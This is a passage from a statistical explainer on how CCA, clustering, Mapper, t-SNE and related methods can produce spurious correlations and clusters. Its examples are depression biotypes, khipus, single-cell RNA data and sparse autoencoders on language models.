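Drysdale and colleagues scanned 50 patients again four to six weeks later, and 90% fell into the same biotype as before. The brain scores are therefore fairly stable, but they would also be stable if patients varied continuously, because most patients would be far enough from any dividing line to stay on the same side.

They also used connectivity alone to assign new patients, who were not in the clustering, to biotypes. The new patients in each biotype had symptom profiles similar to those of the original group. This is good evidence of some real link between connectivity and symptoms, because the assignment did not use the new patients' symptoms. It doesn't show that there are four types, since dividing a continuous population into four would also produce groups with different average symptoms.

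The most striking result came from 124 patients treated for five weeks with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses to the brain through the skull. The table shows how many improved by more than 25% on the symptom scale.

| Biotype | Patients treated | Patients who improved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 41 | 25 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |

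The team did not use treatment results to select connections or form the groups, so the selection cannot have produced these differences directly. A doctor who knew only the biotype would have predicted the outcome correctly for 89 of the 124 patients (72%), compared with 70 (56%) by predicting that everyone would improve. A classifier that combined the biotype with individual connections did better, and was right for about nine in ten patients in a separate group of 30. With so few patients, its true accuracy could be from about 70% to 98%.

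These results may be useful to doctors even if the biotypes are not distinct. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019) that a patient's chance of improving probably varies smoothly with the two brain scores. If so, dividing patients into biotypes makes predictions worse. A patient's predicted chance of improvement would drop from about 80% to about 20% if their scores moved slightly across the border from biotype 1 to biotype 2.

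### What CCA finds in pure noise

CCA returns correlations around 0.95 even for random numbers when there are nearly as many measurements as people, so a correlation that high between brain scans and symptoms can arise by chance. As with the chance correlations in the first section, each measurement is an arrow in a space with one axis per person. For 220 patients, subtracting the averages leaves 219 dimensions, and combinations of 178 random arrows can reach 178 of them. An arrow in an arbitrary direction has about 81% of its squared length in those 178 dimensions, so for almost any list of symptom ratings, some combination of 178 columns of random numbers has a correlation of about √0.81 = 0.90 with it.

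CCA can also pick the combination of symptoms that is easiest to imitate. Suppose there are p brain measurements and q symptoms, and let a = p/P and b = q/P. In large samples of pure noise, the highest correlation that CCA finds is about

√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)),

as long as a + b is below 1. Once a + b reaches 1, CCA always finds a perfect correlation.

There is also a detection threshold like the one for PCA. A true correlation ρ produces a value above the noise only if

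ρ² > √(ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b))).

The table applies both formulas to 220 patients with 17 symptom ratings.

| Brain measurements | Highest correlation in pure noise | True correlation needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 178 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The correlations Drysdale and colleagues reported are no higher than the 0.99 expected from noise, so by themselves they are not evidence of a link. The values in the table are for measurements chosen without looking at the symptoms. Drysdale and colleagues selected measurements by their correlation with symptoms, which makes the correlations expected from noise even higher.

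### The Dutch retest

Dinga and colleagues had scans of 187 patients from two Dutch studies. Of these, 63 had depression, 47 had an anxiety disorder and 77 had both. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but replaced the doctors' ratings with 17 matching items from a patient questionnaire. From 37,675 connectivity values, they selected the 150 that correlated most strongly with any symptom. CCA then gave correlations of 0.99 and 0.97.

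They then ran a permutation test on the whole analysis, shuffling the symptom ratings among the patients 1,999 times and reselecting 150 connections each time. The top correlation in the shuffled data was at least as high as the real one in 64% of the runs, and the second correlation was at least as high as its real counterpart in 99%.

The standard significance test for CCA gave P < 0.0001 for the same data. Dinga and colleagues point out that this test does not account for the selection step. It would have failed here even without selection, because it relies on an approximation that requires many more people than variables. For pure noise with 187 people, 150 brain measurements and 17 symptoms, the usual test statistic averages about 3,300, while the approximation gives an average of 2,550 and a standard deviation of 71.

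The team also tested the correlations on held-out data. They divided the patients into ten parts, selected connections and fitted the CCA weights on nine parts, and applied the weights to the tenth. Averaged over the ten parts, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.07. With about 19 people in each part, each average has a chance error of roughly 0.08, so both values are consistent with zero.

The weights were also unstable. Dinga and colleagues repeated the selection and CCA 187 times, leaving out a different patient each time. Removing one patient greatly changed the contributions of individual symptoms and connections, and many patients moved to different clusters. Drysdale and colleagues had tested the stability of their clusters only by resampling the finished brain scores, so they could not have detected instability in the earlier steps.

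Finally, Dinga and colleagues tested the clusters. Three was the best number of clusters by the original study's criterion. They then repeatedly simulated 187 points from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same variances and covariance as the brain scores, and clustered them in the same way. The simulated data often gave equally distinct clusters (P = 0.45 by the original criterion and 0.19 by another). Nobody had run such a test on the original data.

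The retest leaves open whether connectivity and symptoms are related. With 150 brain measurements and 187 patients, the threshold formula implies that a true correlation must be about 0.80 to be detected. A true correlation of 0.5, which would be a major discovery in psychiatry, would probably have gone undetected in both the permutation test and the held-out data. Dinga and colleagues also caution that theirs was not an exact replication. About 30% of their patients were not actively depressed when scanned, and the scans came from four sites with different average severity. Correcting for site removes any real effect of depression that coincides with those differences. The retest does establish that this procedure can return nearly perfect correlations and plausible clusters when its own tests find no evidence of real structure.

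### Selecting features on the same patients

The selection step can create a strong correlation even without CCA. Suppose an analyst has 37,675 independent columns of random numbers for 187 people and picks the 150 that correlate most strongly with one symptom. By chance, each of the 150 will have a correlation of at least 0.21 with the symptom, positive or negative. The analyst then flips the sign of the negatively correlated columns and adds up all 150. The parts unrelated to the symptom largely cancel, while the small chance correlations add up. The total has a correlation of about 0.95 with the symptom, although the analyst has not fitted any weights. Real connectivity values are correlated with one another, so they cancel less well and the effect is smaller.

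Testing the total on held-out patients reveals the problem only if the analyst sets those patients aside before selecting columns. Columns selected using all 187 patients already match everyone's symptoms, so the correlation in any 19 patients is still about 0.95. If the analyst selects columns using only 168 patients, the correlation in the other 19 is zero on average.

The same applies to a permutation test. If the analyst keeps the 150 selected columns and reruns only the last step on shuffled symptoms, the comparison favors the real data, because the columns were chosen to match the real symptoms. For each shuffle, the analyst has to repeat the selection from all 37,675 columns, along with any other choice that depends on the symptoms, such as the number of columns to keep.

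Shuffling doesn't guard against differences between hospitals, such as different scanners, so both teams also removed average differences between sites before looking for correlations.

### The original group's reply

Members of the original group responded to a preprint of the Dutch study. In *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, 2018), they wrote that they had not extensively tested the stability of the correlations in their earlier work. This time, they split the same 220 patients at random 1,000 times, each time using 90% to select connections and fit CCA and the remaining 10% to test the result.

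Their results confirmed the overfitting. As they increased the number of connections towards 190, the correlation rose above 0.9 in the patients used for fitting but fell towards 0.1 in the held-out patients. The original analysis had used about 178 connections. With only 20, the typical held-out correlation was 0.56. This fits the threshold formula, under which 20 measurements can reveal much weaker links than 178 can.

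Grosenick and colleagues did better with regularised CCA, which penalises large weights to make fitting noise harder. With 160 connections, the held-out correlation rose to 0.735. They chose this setting by comparing more than a thousand combinations of penalties and numbers of connections on the same held-out patients, which must have inflated the figure somewhat. They acknowledged that a proper estimate of predictive accuracy would need a further set of patients. But chance correlations across 220 patients have a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so the tuning is unlikely to explain most of the correlation. The reply is therefore reasonable evidence that connectivity and symptoms were related in these patients, though a fresh sample would be more convincing.

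They also suggested why the Dutch team might have found nothing. Anxiety in depression and anxiety in panic disorder might have different causes in the brain, so mixing the diagnoses could obscure a real link. To test this, they assembled 184 patients with depression, anxiety disorders or both, who had been scanned on four machines, and processed the scans by the Dutch method. In the original sample, 14 of 16 symptoms had more correlations with connectivity than expected by chance, compared with 10 in the mixed sample, where the effects were small. This supports their explanation, but they changed both the patients and the processing, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

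In their reply, Grosenick and colleagues did not test whether the patients form distinct clusters. They wrote that four groups were not the only possible solution and that rating each patient on several continuous scales might work better. Dinga and colleagues had recommended much the same, so the two teams still disagreed mainly about how reliable the scales were.

### Biotypes since the dispute

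Later studies disagree on the number of subtypes. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes* lists studies that found two, three or four, and notes that a much larger study reached the opposite result from Drysdale and colleagues on how subtypes relate to symptoms. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, published in 2026, found three subtypes in each of two data sets. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* found six, using scans taken both at rest and during tasks.

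The study with six biotypes also clustered a random half of its participants, assigned the others to the resulting groups, and found similar brain profiles in both halves. This is weaker support than it seems, because assigning people to the group their brain scores most resemble will make the group averages look alike in both halves even if everyone belongs to one continuous population. Comparing a measure that wasn't used to assign people, as Drysdale and colleagues did with symptoms, is a better test.

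Samples have grown considerably. *Heterogeneity of brain functional connectivity, transcriptome, and neurotransmitter profiles* looked for subtypes among 829 patients, and *Connectome Gradient‐Based Subtyping of Major Depressive Disorder* (Liu and Guo, 2026) looked for them among 1,067. Larger samples make the group averages more precise, but they don't show that the groups are distinct.

Members of the original group have also continued the work. In *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity*, Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues (2024) studied a large sample from a single site, which avoids differences between hospitals' scanners. They name overfitting and the need for larger samples among the field's main technical problems.

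Linking scans to symptoms may also miss some real subtypes. *Parsing Clinical and Neurobiological Sources of Heterogeneity in Depression* (2025) reports evidence that several different brain profiles can lead to the same symptoms. CCA would miss these differences because it keeps only the brain patterns that correlate with symptoms. The differences could still matter for treatment if patients with the same symptoms need different therapies.

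### How many people CCA needs

Dinga and colleagues counted about 1.3 patients per variable in the original procedure. Introductory textbooks recommend between 10 and 42, which would mean about 1,700 to 7,000 patients for the 167 variables (150 connections and 17 symptoms).

The right number depends on how strong the true correlation is. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs of data sets with a known correlation. They drew samples of various sizes, ran CCA on each and compared the results with the true values. In small samples, CCA overestimated the correlation in the data used for fitting and underestimated it in held-out data. The weights, which researchers use to judge which connections and symptoms matter, had almost nothing in common from one small sample to the next.

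Helmer and colleagues estimated that a true correlation of 0.3 requires roughly 50 people per variable, counting the variables in both sets. They found that typical studies of brain and behaviour have about five. If the variables are divided equally between the two sets, the noise formula gives a correlation of 0.60 at five people per variable, and a true correlation has to exceed 0.33 to stand out. A true correlation of 0.3 would therefore be indistinguishable from noise, and the study would report about twice its true value. At 50 people per variable, theory predicts a measured correlation of 0.33, only 10% too high. With 187 patients, the rule of 50 would allow only three variables in total.

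Helmer and colleagues also tested partial least squares, a related method that maximises covariance instead of correlation. Its weights were often similar from sample to sample even when they were far from the true weights, so this similarity is not enough to show that the weights are right. In small samples, the method tends to return the first principal component of each data set, whether or not that component is related to the link between them.

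Real data show a similar pattern. In *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) used brain scans and cognitive test scores from 40,514 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They fitted CCA to samples of increasing size and tested each result on a separate half of the participants. With 50 people, the average correlation was 1.00 in the sample and −0.03 in the test half. The smallest sample in which CCA clearly did better than on permuted data had 487 people. Even with about 20,000 people, the correlation in the test half reached only 0.33.

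The number of participants needed also depended on who took part. With 487 people who had a history of psychoactive substance use, the average test correlation was 0.24. Reaching the same value with healthy participants took 1,116 people. This gives some support to the argument that studies of carefully chosen patients need fewer people. But these scans measured the brain's wiring rather than its activity at rest, and the tests measured cognition rather than depression, so the figure of 487 may not apply to biotypes. The original clustering sample and the Dutch sample were each less than half that size.

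Research on other psychiatric disorders often has the same problems. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* (Vieira, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies that used CCA or partial least squares. Most of the studies were at risk of bias because they had too few people per variable, tested their results only on the data used for fitting, or both.

A researcher who can't recruit more patients can reduce the number of variables. One way is to run PCA on the scans and pass only the leading components to CCA. PCA doesn't use the symptoms, so this reduction can't favour connections that happen to match them, although it may discard a weak pattern that matters. In *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this approach on 936 healthy adults and compared the results from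 different subgroups of 468. They found that CCA was stable only with enough people per variable and a strong enough true relationship.

Some CCA results do hold up in new data. An earlier study of healthy adults had linked a pattern of brain connectivity to a scale running from favourable traits and circumstances to unfavourable ones. In *The positive–negative mode link between brain connectivity, demographics and behaviour*, Goyal, Moraczewski and colleagues (2022) preregistered their analysis plan and applied the same methods to a separate data set of young people. They reported that the methods again produced a measure of well-being. This measure is a continuous scale and does not divide people into types.

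## Retesting published clusters of patients, voters and cells

Dinga and colleagues compared their depression clusters with clusters found in data simulated from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same variances and covariance as the real data. Researchers could run this check on almost any published clustering, but few do. *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims* (Topaz, 2026) surveyed ten studies that had used Mapper, a popular method, to find subgroups, and found that only one had compared its graphs with a null model.

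Topaz then retested four published results, on breast cancers, members of Congress, basketball players and brain tumours. In all four, a single population with the same covariance as the real data could produce equally large differences between groups, once Topaz left out groups with only one member.

### How Mapper finds groups

Mapper summarises a cloud of points as a graph. The analyst first chooses a filter, which gives every point a number, such as its projection on the first principal component. Mapper then takes four steps:

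1. It covers the range of filter values with overlapping intervals.
2. For each interval, it collects the points whose values fall inside.
3. It clusters the points in each interval separately. Every cluster becomes a node of the graph.
4. It links two nodes whenever their clusters share a point, which can happen because the intervals overlap.

Researchers look for communities of densely linked nodes in a Mapper graph and often interpret them as subtypes. The graph depends heavily on the filter, the intervals and the clustering method. Topaz cites a proof that for any data set and any graph, some choice of settings makes Mapper return that graph.

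Even with sensible settings, Mapper can divide a single elongated cloud into communities with very different averages. Suppose 50 measurements each have a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The first principal component then gives all the measurements equal weight. People two standard deviations above the mean on this component score about 1.4 above the mean on every measurement, and people at the other end score about 1.4 below. Mapper puts the two ends in different intervals, so they tend to land in different communities, almost three standard deviations apart on every measurement. In a round cloud, the same two positions would be less than 0.6 apart on each measurement.

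The one earlier study with a null model used a round cloud, in which all measurements are independent and vary equally. Real data can pass a test against this null model just by having correlated measurements. Shuffling people among the communities can also give false positives. In the example, two random groups of 100 people would typically differ by only about 0.1, so the test would find a significant difference between the ends of the cloud even though there is only one population. For a simplified version of Mapper, Topaz proves that this shuffling test finds such communities significant whenever there is enough data.

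### Four retests

Topaz divides the measurements into two fixed halves and averages each half over the members of each community. The test statistic is the largest difference between any two communities in either average. For the null model, Topaz simulates a data set of the same size from a single normal distribution with the observed covariance, then reruns the whole procedure, from the filter to the communities. It repeats this 100 or 200 times to get the P-value.

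| Data | Size | Communities | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 336 samples, 1,500 genes | 6 | 0.24 |
| Breast cancer, with survival as a second filter | 336 samples, 1,500 genes | 6 | 0.10 |
| US House of Representatives, 2008 | 438 members, 688 votes | 3 | 0.95 |
| Basketball players, 2010–11 | 452 players, 7 statistics | 40 | below 0.005 |
| Basketball players, without single-player communities | 452 players, 7 statistics | 14 | 1.00 |
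| Lower-grade glioma | 534 tumours, 4,500 genes | 13 | below 0.01 |
| Lower-grade glioma, without the single-tumour community | 534 tumours, 4,500 genes | 12 | 0.20 |

Outliers caused both low P-values. The statistic takes the largest difference between any two communities, so one player with extreme figures can determine it, and 26 of the 40 basketball communities had only one player. Topaz decided to exclude these communities after seeing the results, which weakens the conclusion somewhat. But in the basketball data, the test rejected the null model when they were included and did not when they were excluded, for all 20 Mapper settings and all 51 ways of halving the measurements that Topaz tried.

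The retests are not exact replications. Three of the original analyses used a commercial program no longer sold as a separate product, so Topaz adjusted open-source software until it gave similar graphs.

### Real groups that the test misses

Members of the House belong to two parties, and the Mapper communities matched the parties closely, so the P-value of 0.95 means the test failed to detect real groups. The covariance already contains the distance between the parties, so the null model reproduces it. If all Democrats sat at −1 on the main voting axis and all Republicans at 1, the simulated cloud would have the same variance along this axis, but it would form a bell curve that continues past −2 and 2. Its outermost communities could then lie further apart than the parties do.

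The same thing happened in Topaz's simulations. When two groups differed in all ten measurements, the test rejected the null model in none of 200 data sets, even at the largest separation. It did little better when the groups differed in a few measurements or only in their correlations, rejecting the null model in at most 11% of data sets. For single bell-shaped populations, it gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of data sets, close to the intended 5%. But it rejected the null model in 79.5% of data sets from a single heavy-tailed population, and in 23% from a single skewed one.

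None of the simulations, then, shows the test reliably detecting real groups. The test also missed the well-established molecular subtypes of glioma. A high P-value therefore does little to rule out subtypes, but it does mean that the differences between Mapper's communities are not good evidence for them. Anyone who claims a new subtype needs other support.

### Measuring how tight the clusters are

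A different statistic can reveal the parties under the same null model. Splitting a normal distribution at its mean leaves 36% of the variance within the two halves, while splitting voters into two tight parties leaves almost none. SigClust, a test from 2008, uses this difference by dividing the data into two clusters, calculating the share of variance that remains within them, and comparing it with the share for data drawn from a single normal distribution with the estimated covariance.

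The gap statistic, introduced in 2001, is used to choose the number of clusters, K. For each K, it compares the squared distances within clusters with those in structureless reference data spread evenly over a box, aligned with either the original axes or the principal components. The original rule picks the smallest K whose gap is at least as large as the gap for K + 1, allowing for simulation error, so it can return K = 1. Some analysts instead pick the K with the largest gap.

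Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, turned a common rule of thumb into a test. Analysts often plot the total squared distance within clusters, H, against K and look for an elbow, where extra clusters stop helping much. The elbow statistic measures how sharp the bend is:

δ(K) = (H(K−1) − H(K)) / (H(K) − H(K+1)) − 1.

If the third cluster reduces H four times as much as the fourth does, δ(3) is 3. Pérez-Reche calculates the same quantity for many reference data sets and gets a separate P-value for each K, so the test can detect structure at several scales.

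Pérez-Reche measured false alarms by running these methods on four kinds of structureless data, with 100 data sets of each kind. The table shows how many times each method found clusters. For the bell-shaped clouds, the elbow and gap statistics used reference boxes aligned with the principal components.

| Method | Evenly filled square (N = 2) | Bell-shaped cloud (N = 2) | Evenly filled cube (N = 20) | Bell-shaped cloud (N = 20) |
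|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow statistic, each K tested separately | 22 | 18 | 28 | 6 |
| Elbow statistic, corrected for testing many K | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Gap statistic, original rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap statistic, largest gap | 89 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| SigClust | 73 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

SigClust's 73 false alarms come from its null model, which is a single bell curve. Splitting evenly spread data in half leaves only 25% of the variance within the halves, so the data look more tightly clustered than a bell curve would. This matters less in 20 dimensions, because data spread evenly through a cube look nearly bell-shaped when projected onto most directions.

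In simulations of real clusters in four settings, the original gap rule found the true number of clusters in 81, 99, 69 and 100 of 100 data sets, and the corrected elbow statistic flagged it in 80, 99, 69 and 100. These results do not support, as a general statement, Pérez-Reche's claim that the gap rule does far worse when the data contain real clusters that overlap or have several scales. The elbow statistic does have the advantage that it can flag two large groups and the smaller groups inside them in the same analysis.

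Changing the reference box can change the result. In a classic data set of 150 iris flowers from three species, hierarchical clustering gave significant structure at two, three and five groups when the box was aligned with the original axes. When the box was aligned with the principal components, only the division into three groups was significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for testing many different numbers of groups.

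### Knotted cords and two null models

Inka record-keepers stored numbers, and possibly stories, on knotted cords called khipus. Contreras (2026), in *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, described 619 khipus by 27 features, such as the number of cords and the direction of their twist. Contreras then mapped the khipus in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar objects close together, and clustered them on the map. This gave three clusters of 17, 159 and 443 khipus.

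Contreras judged the separation by the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean the clusters barely separate. The clusters scored 0.82 on the map but only 0.06 in the original 27 features.

Contreras compared the score of 0.06 with two null models, running the full procedure 1,000 times for each. Against normal data with the same means and covariance, the P-value was 0.036, so the clusters would pass the usual 5% threshold. Against data with each feature shuffled separately, the P-value was 0.949.

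The difference arises because many khipu features are skewed and full of zeros, which shuffling keeps and a normal distribution smooths out. The shuffled data scored 0.26 on average, well above the real data, so zeros alone can produce better-separated clusters than the real khipus show. Column shuffling was the null model that was too easy to beat when the data were correlated noise, but here it is the harder one. A fairer null model would keep both the zeros and the correlations, which neither of these does.

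The clusters follow a real pattern in how the khipus were documented, not in the khipus themselves. In the smallest cluster, nobody had recorded the twist direction of any cord. A simple decision tree predicted the correct cluster for 91% of khipus using only how completely each one was documented. Always guessing the largest cluster would have been right for 72%.

In one subset of 467 khipus, even the shuffled null model gave a P-value of 0.009. After Contreras removed 37 records from a single contributor's account, the P-value rose to 0.93. Contreras had interpreted the clusters as types of khipu in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew that interpretation in November 2026.

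### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Biologists can count the RNA molecules from each gene in thousands of individual cells. They usually cluster the cells into presumed types and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Doing both with the same data is called double dipping, and it makes ordinary P-values invalid. The clustering algorithm forms groups that are as different as possible, but the test is valid only if the groups were chosen before seeing the data.

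Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, simulated 500 cells of the same type with five genes each. When they split the cells into two groups with K-means, all five genes had small P-values for a difference between the groups. If an analyst splits 500 cells at the median of a single bell-shaped measurement, the means of the two halves differ by about 30 standard errors.

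Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, used hierarchical clustering to divide 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, into three clusters. An ordinary test gave a P-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, even though all the cells were of one type. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the tutorials of two popular software packages, Seurat and Monocle3, recommended this kind of analysis.

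Holding out some cells does not solve the problem, just as it did not for the study that found six depression biotypes. The analyst must still assign the held-out cells to clusters using the same gene counts that the test uses, so the groups again differ because of how they were defined.

Cross-validation can mislead in a similar way. In *Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Popp and colleagues (2023) examined a check used in a published cell atlas. The check clusters all the cells, then tests whether a classifier trained on some of them can predict the clusters of the others. They simulated 100 cells of a single type, with two genes, and divided them into five clusters. The classifier predicted 95% of the cells correctly because it had learned where the clustering algorithm drew its boundaries, so its accuracy was not evidence that the clusters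 were real cell types.

### Selective inference

One remedy is to correct the P-value for the way the clusters arose. Gao and colleagues compare the observed difference only with other data sets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. Their method works as follows:

1. Cluster the data and measure the distance d between the centres of two clusters.
2. Move the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their centres, keeping everything else fixed.
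3. Find the set S of all distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters.
4. Calculate how often chance would give a distance of at least d, counting only distances in S.

If φ is the distance that chance would produce between two fixed groups with equal true means, the P-value is

Pr(φ ≥ d and φ is in S) / Pr(φ is in S).

Suppose two clusters have 50 cells each, with two measurements per cell and a noise standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 1.60 apart. An ordinary test gives a P-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. But if the algorithm would have returned these clusters only at distances of 1.58 or more, the corrected P-value is 0.45, because 1.60 is barely above that minimum.

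For the 600 memory T cells, the corrected P-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. Gao and colleagues also tested a mix of 200 cells from each of three different types, and the largest corrected P-value was about 5 × 10⁻²⁸. On simulated noise, their P-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 5% threshold gives 5% false positives.

The correction can hide real differences. In measurements of 107 penguins, three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked far apart had P-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. Their distances were close to the edge of S, where the test has little power. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) describes a randomised version of the test that works with any rule for merging clusters, and reports that it has substantially more power.

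The method assumes normally distributed noise with a known covariance. Gao and colleagues could estimate the covariance from 9,303 other memory T cells, but a biologist looking for an unknown cell type has no such sample. Gene counts also don't fit the normal assumption well, because they are whole numbers and often small. When Neufeld and colleagues applied the test to the logarithms of simulated counts, it gave too many false positives. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to single genes but also assumes normal data.

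### Splitting the counts

Count splitting creates two tables that describe the same cells. Suppose a cell has ten RNA molecules from some gene. The analyst tosses a coin for each molecule to assign it to a training table or a test table, then does the same for every gene and cell. The analyst clusters the cells using only the training table. Because both tables contain the same cells, the analyst can apply the cluster labels to the test table without looking at its counts.

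Splitting the counts into two tables works if the original counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The two halves of each count are then independent, so noise that influenced the clusters does not reappear in the test. The analyst can use any clustering algorithm. However, each table has only half the molecules, which makes both the clusters and the test less precise. An uneven split can make one more precise and the other less so.

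Real gene counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. If a count has a mean of 5 and a variance of 10, its two halves have a correlation of 1/3, so double dipping is still a problem, though a weaker one. Neufeld and colleagues adapted the method to the negative binomial distribution, which allows for the extra variance. They replace the fair coin with one whose bias is chosen at random for each count. With the right amount of extra randomness, the halves are independent again. In their simulations of identical cells, the method correctly favoured a single cluster and kept false positives at the intended rate.

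The analyst has to know how much extra variance each gene has, and an incorrect value makes the halves dependent again. The analyst also has to decide what counts as noise. When Gao and colleagues estimated the covariance from other memory T cells, they treated all ordinary variation among such cells as noise. Poisson count splitting treats only the randomness of counting as noise. If cells of one type vary gradually, for example with age, count splitting can correctly find that two halves of this range differ, although there is no boundary between them. A small P-value from either method shows that the averages differ, but not that the cells form distinct types.

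### Simulating a single cell type

Other methods for single-cell data compare the real clusters with those in a simulated single population, as Topaz's test does. *ClusterDE* generates artificial cells that resemble the real ones but fill any gaps between types. It runs the same clustering and gene tests on both sets, subtracts each gene's artificial score from its real score, and keeps only genes whose difference exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is set to limit the expected share of false discoveries, for example to 5%.

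Significance-based clustering uses such a comparison to decide how many clusters to form. Grabski and colleagues' 2023 method arranges the cells in a tree and works down from the top. At each branch, it simulates cells from one population and keeps the split only if the real groups are more clearly separated than groups of simulated cells. The analyst no longer chooses the number of clusters, but has to run many simulations and trust the model of a single population. If real cells of one type vary in ways the model leaves out, the method can split them, just as Topaz's test rejected a single population with heavy tails.

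Ramseier, Navia and colleagues use artificial genes for a similar purpose in *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing*. These knockoffs imitate real genes but carry no information about cell types, so any difference they show between clusters measures the effect of double dipping. Most popular clustering tools still do not test their clusters, according to *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (2025), which presents another method for doing so.

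### Maps that exaggerate clusters

Biologists often first see clusters on a two-dimensional map drawn by UMAP or a related method, t-SNE. For every pair of points i and j, t-SNE converts the distance dᵢⱼ into the probability that i would choose j as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all points k other than i. The width σᵢ adapts to each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. The algorithm then arranges the points on the map so that similar probabilities calculated from the map match these as closely as possible.

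Adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE map unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the formula by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. After adding 1,000 to both squared distances, the distances are 31.6 and 31.8, so the clusters have almost vanished, but the map is the same.

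Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that a perfectly clustered map can come from data with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. They also constructed a data set with far weaker clusters than a real set of 2,638 blood cells, but with a map almost impossible to tell from the original.

The theorem shows that you can't tell from a map how strong the clusters are. But the impostor keeps the order of all the distances, and every point still has the same nearest neighbours, so the theorem doesn't show that t-SNE creates clusters from nothing. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even be useful, because independent noise with variance 1 in N dimensions adds about 2N to each, and t-SNE can ignore most of this increase. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that sufficiently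 well-separated clusters appear on the map.

Data with nearly equal distances between points carry a greater risk of false clusters. Bergam and colleagues proved that if all points are equally far apart, arbitrarily small changes to the distances can produce any map that t-SNE can draw. In their example with 200 points, changing the squared distances by at most 1% gave strikingly different maps. In independent noise with 20,000 dimensions, squared distances vary by about 1% by chance. But they designed their changes deliberately, so the proof doesn't establish how often chance alone would produce convincing clusters.

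Maps can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues placed one extra point at the centre of a dataset with two clusters, and the clusters disappeared from the map. In many dimensions, the centre is closer to every point than the points are to one another, so the extra point becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point.

In the khipu study, shuffling the data removed every relation between the features, but about 16% of the shuffled data sets still produced UMAP maps with a silhouette score of at least 0.82. A map with three clearly separate clusters was therefore weak evidence for distinct types of khipu.

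*DRtool* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) tests whether two groups on a map are separate in the original data. It connects all the points in a tree with the smallest possible total length and counts how many paths cross between the groups. Few crossings suggest a real gap. For comparison, the test simulates a single cluster that is deliberately sparse near the boundary. This makes false alarms rare, and they occurred in only 2 of 500 simulated data sets that had no gap.

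The test can miss real gaps that a map shows. In a sample of 3,000 immune cells, UMAP separated two groups whose levels of one marker, CD161, did not overlap. The test gave a P-value of 0.87 for the 242 cells in these groups. Lin and Fukuyama then drew larger samples from the K-means cluster that contained both groups. The P-value fell to 0.17 with 4,000 cells and below 0.01 with 5,000.

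## Interpretable features in networks with random weights

Researchers also use unsupervised learning to look inside language models. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, which the model's layers update in turn. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers, so each token is a point in 2,304 dimensions. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers suspect that a model represents each concept as its own direction, and that it has far more concepts than dimensions, with only a few active for any one token.

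A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find these directions. It takes a token's list h and calculates how active each feature in a large dictionary should be:

z = σ(Eh + e),

where σ sets most of the activations to zero. It then rebuilds the list by adding up the directions of the active features,

ĥ = Dz + d.

Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts E, D, e and d to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping few features active. An SAE represents each point by a sum of several features, whereas k-means uses a single centre.

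A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers ask a language model to read texts in which a feature is active and write a short description of the feature. They then test how well a language model can use the description to predict where the feature is active in other texts. The result is the feature's interpretability score.

An SAE trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B has about 217,000 data points per dimension, which is plenty by the standards of the earlier cases and enough to reduce the PCA stretch in pure noise to 0.2%. But each feature is active on only some of those tokens. With 73,728 features, of which 160 are active per token, the average feature is active on about 1.1 million tokens. A feature active on one token in a million has only 500 examples, fewer than the number of dimensions.

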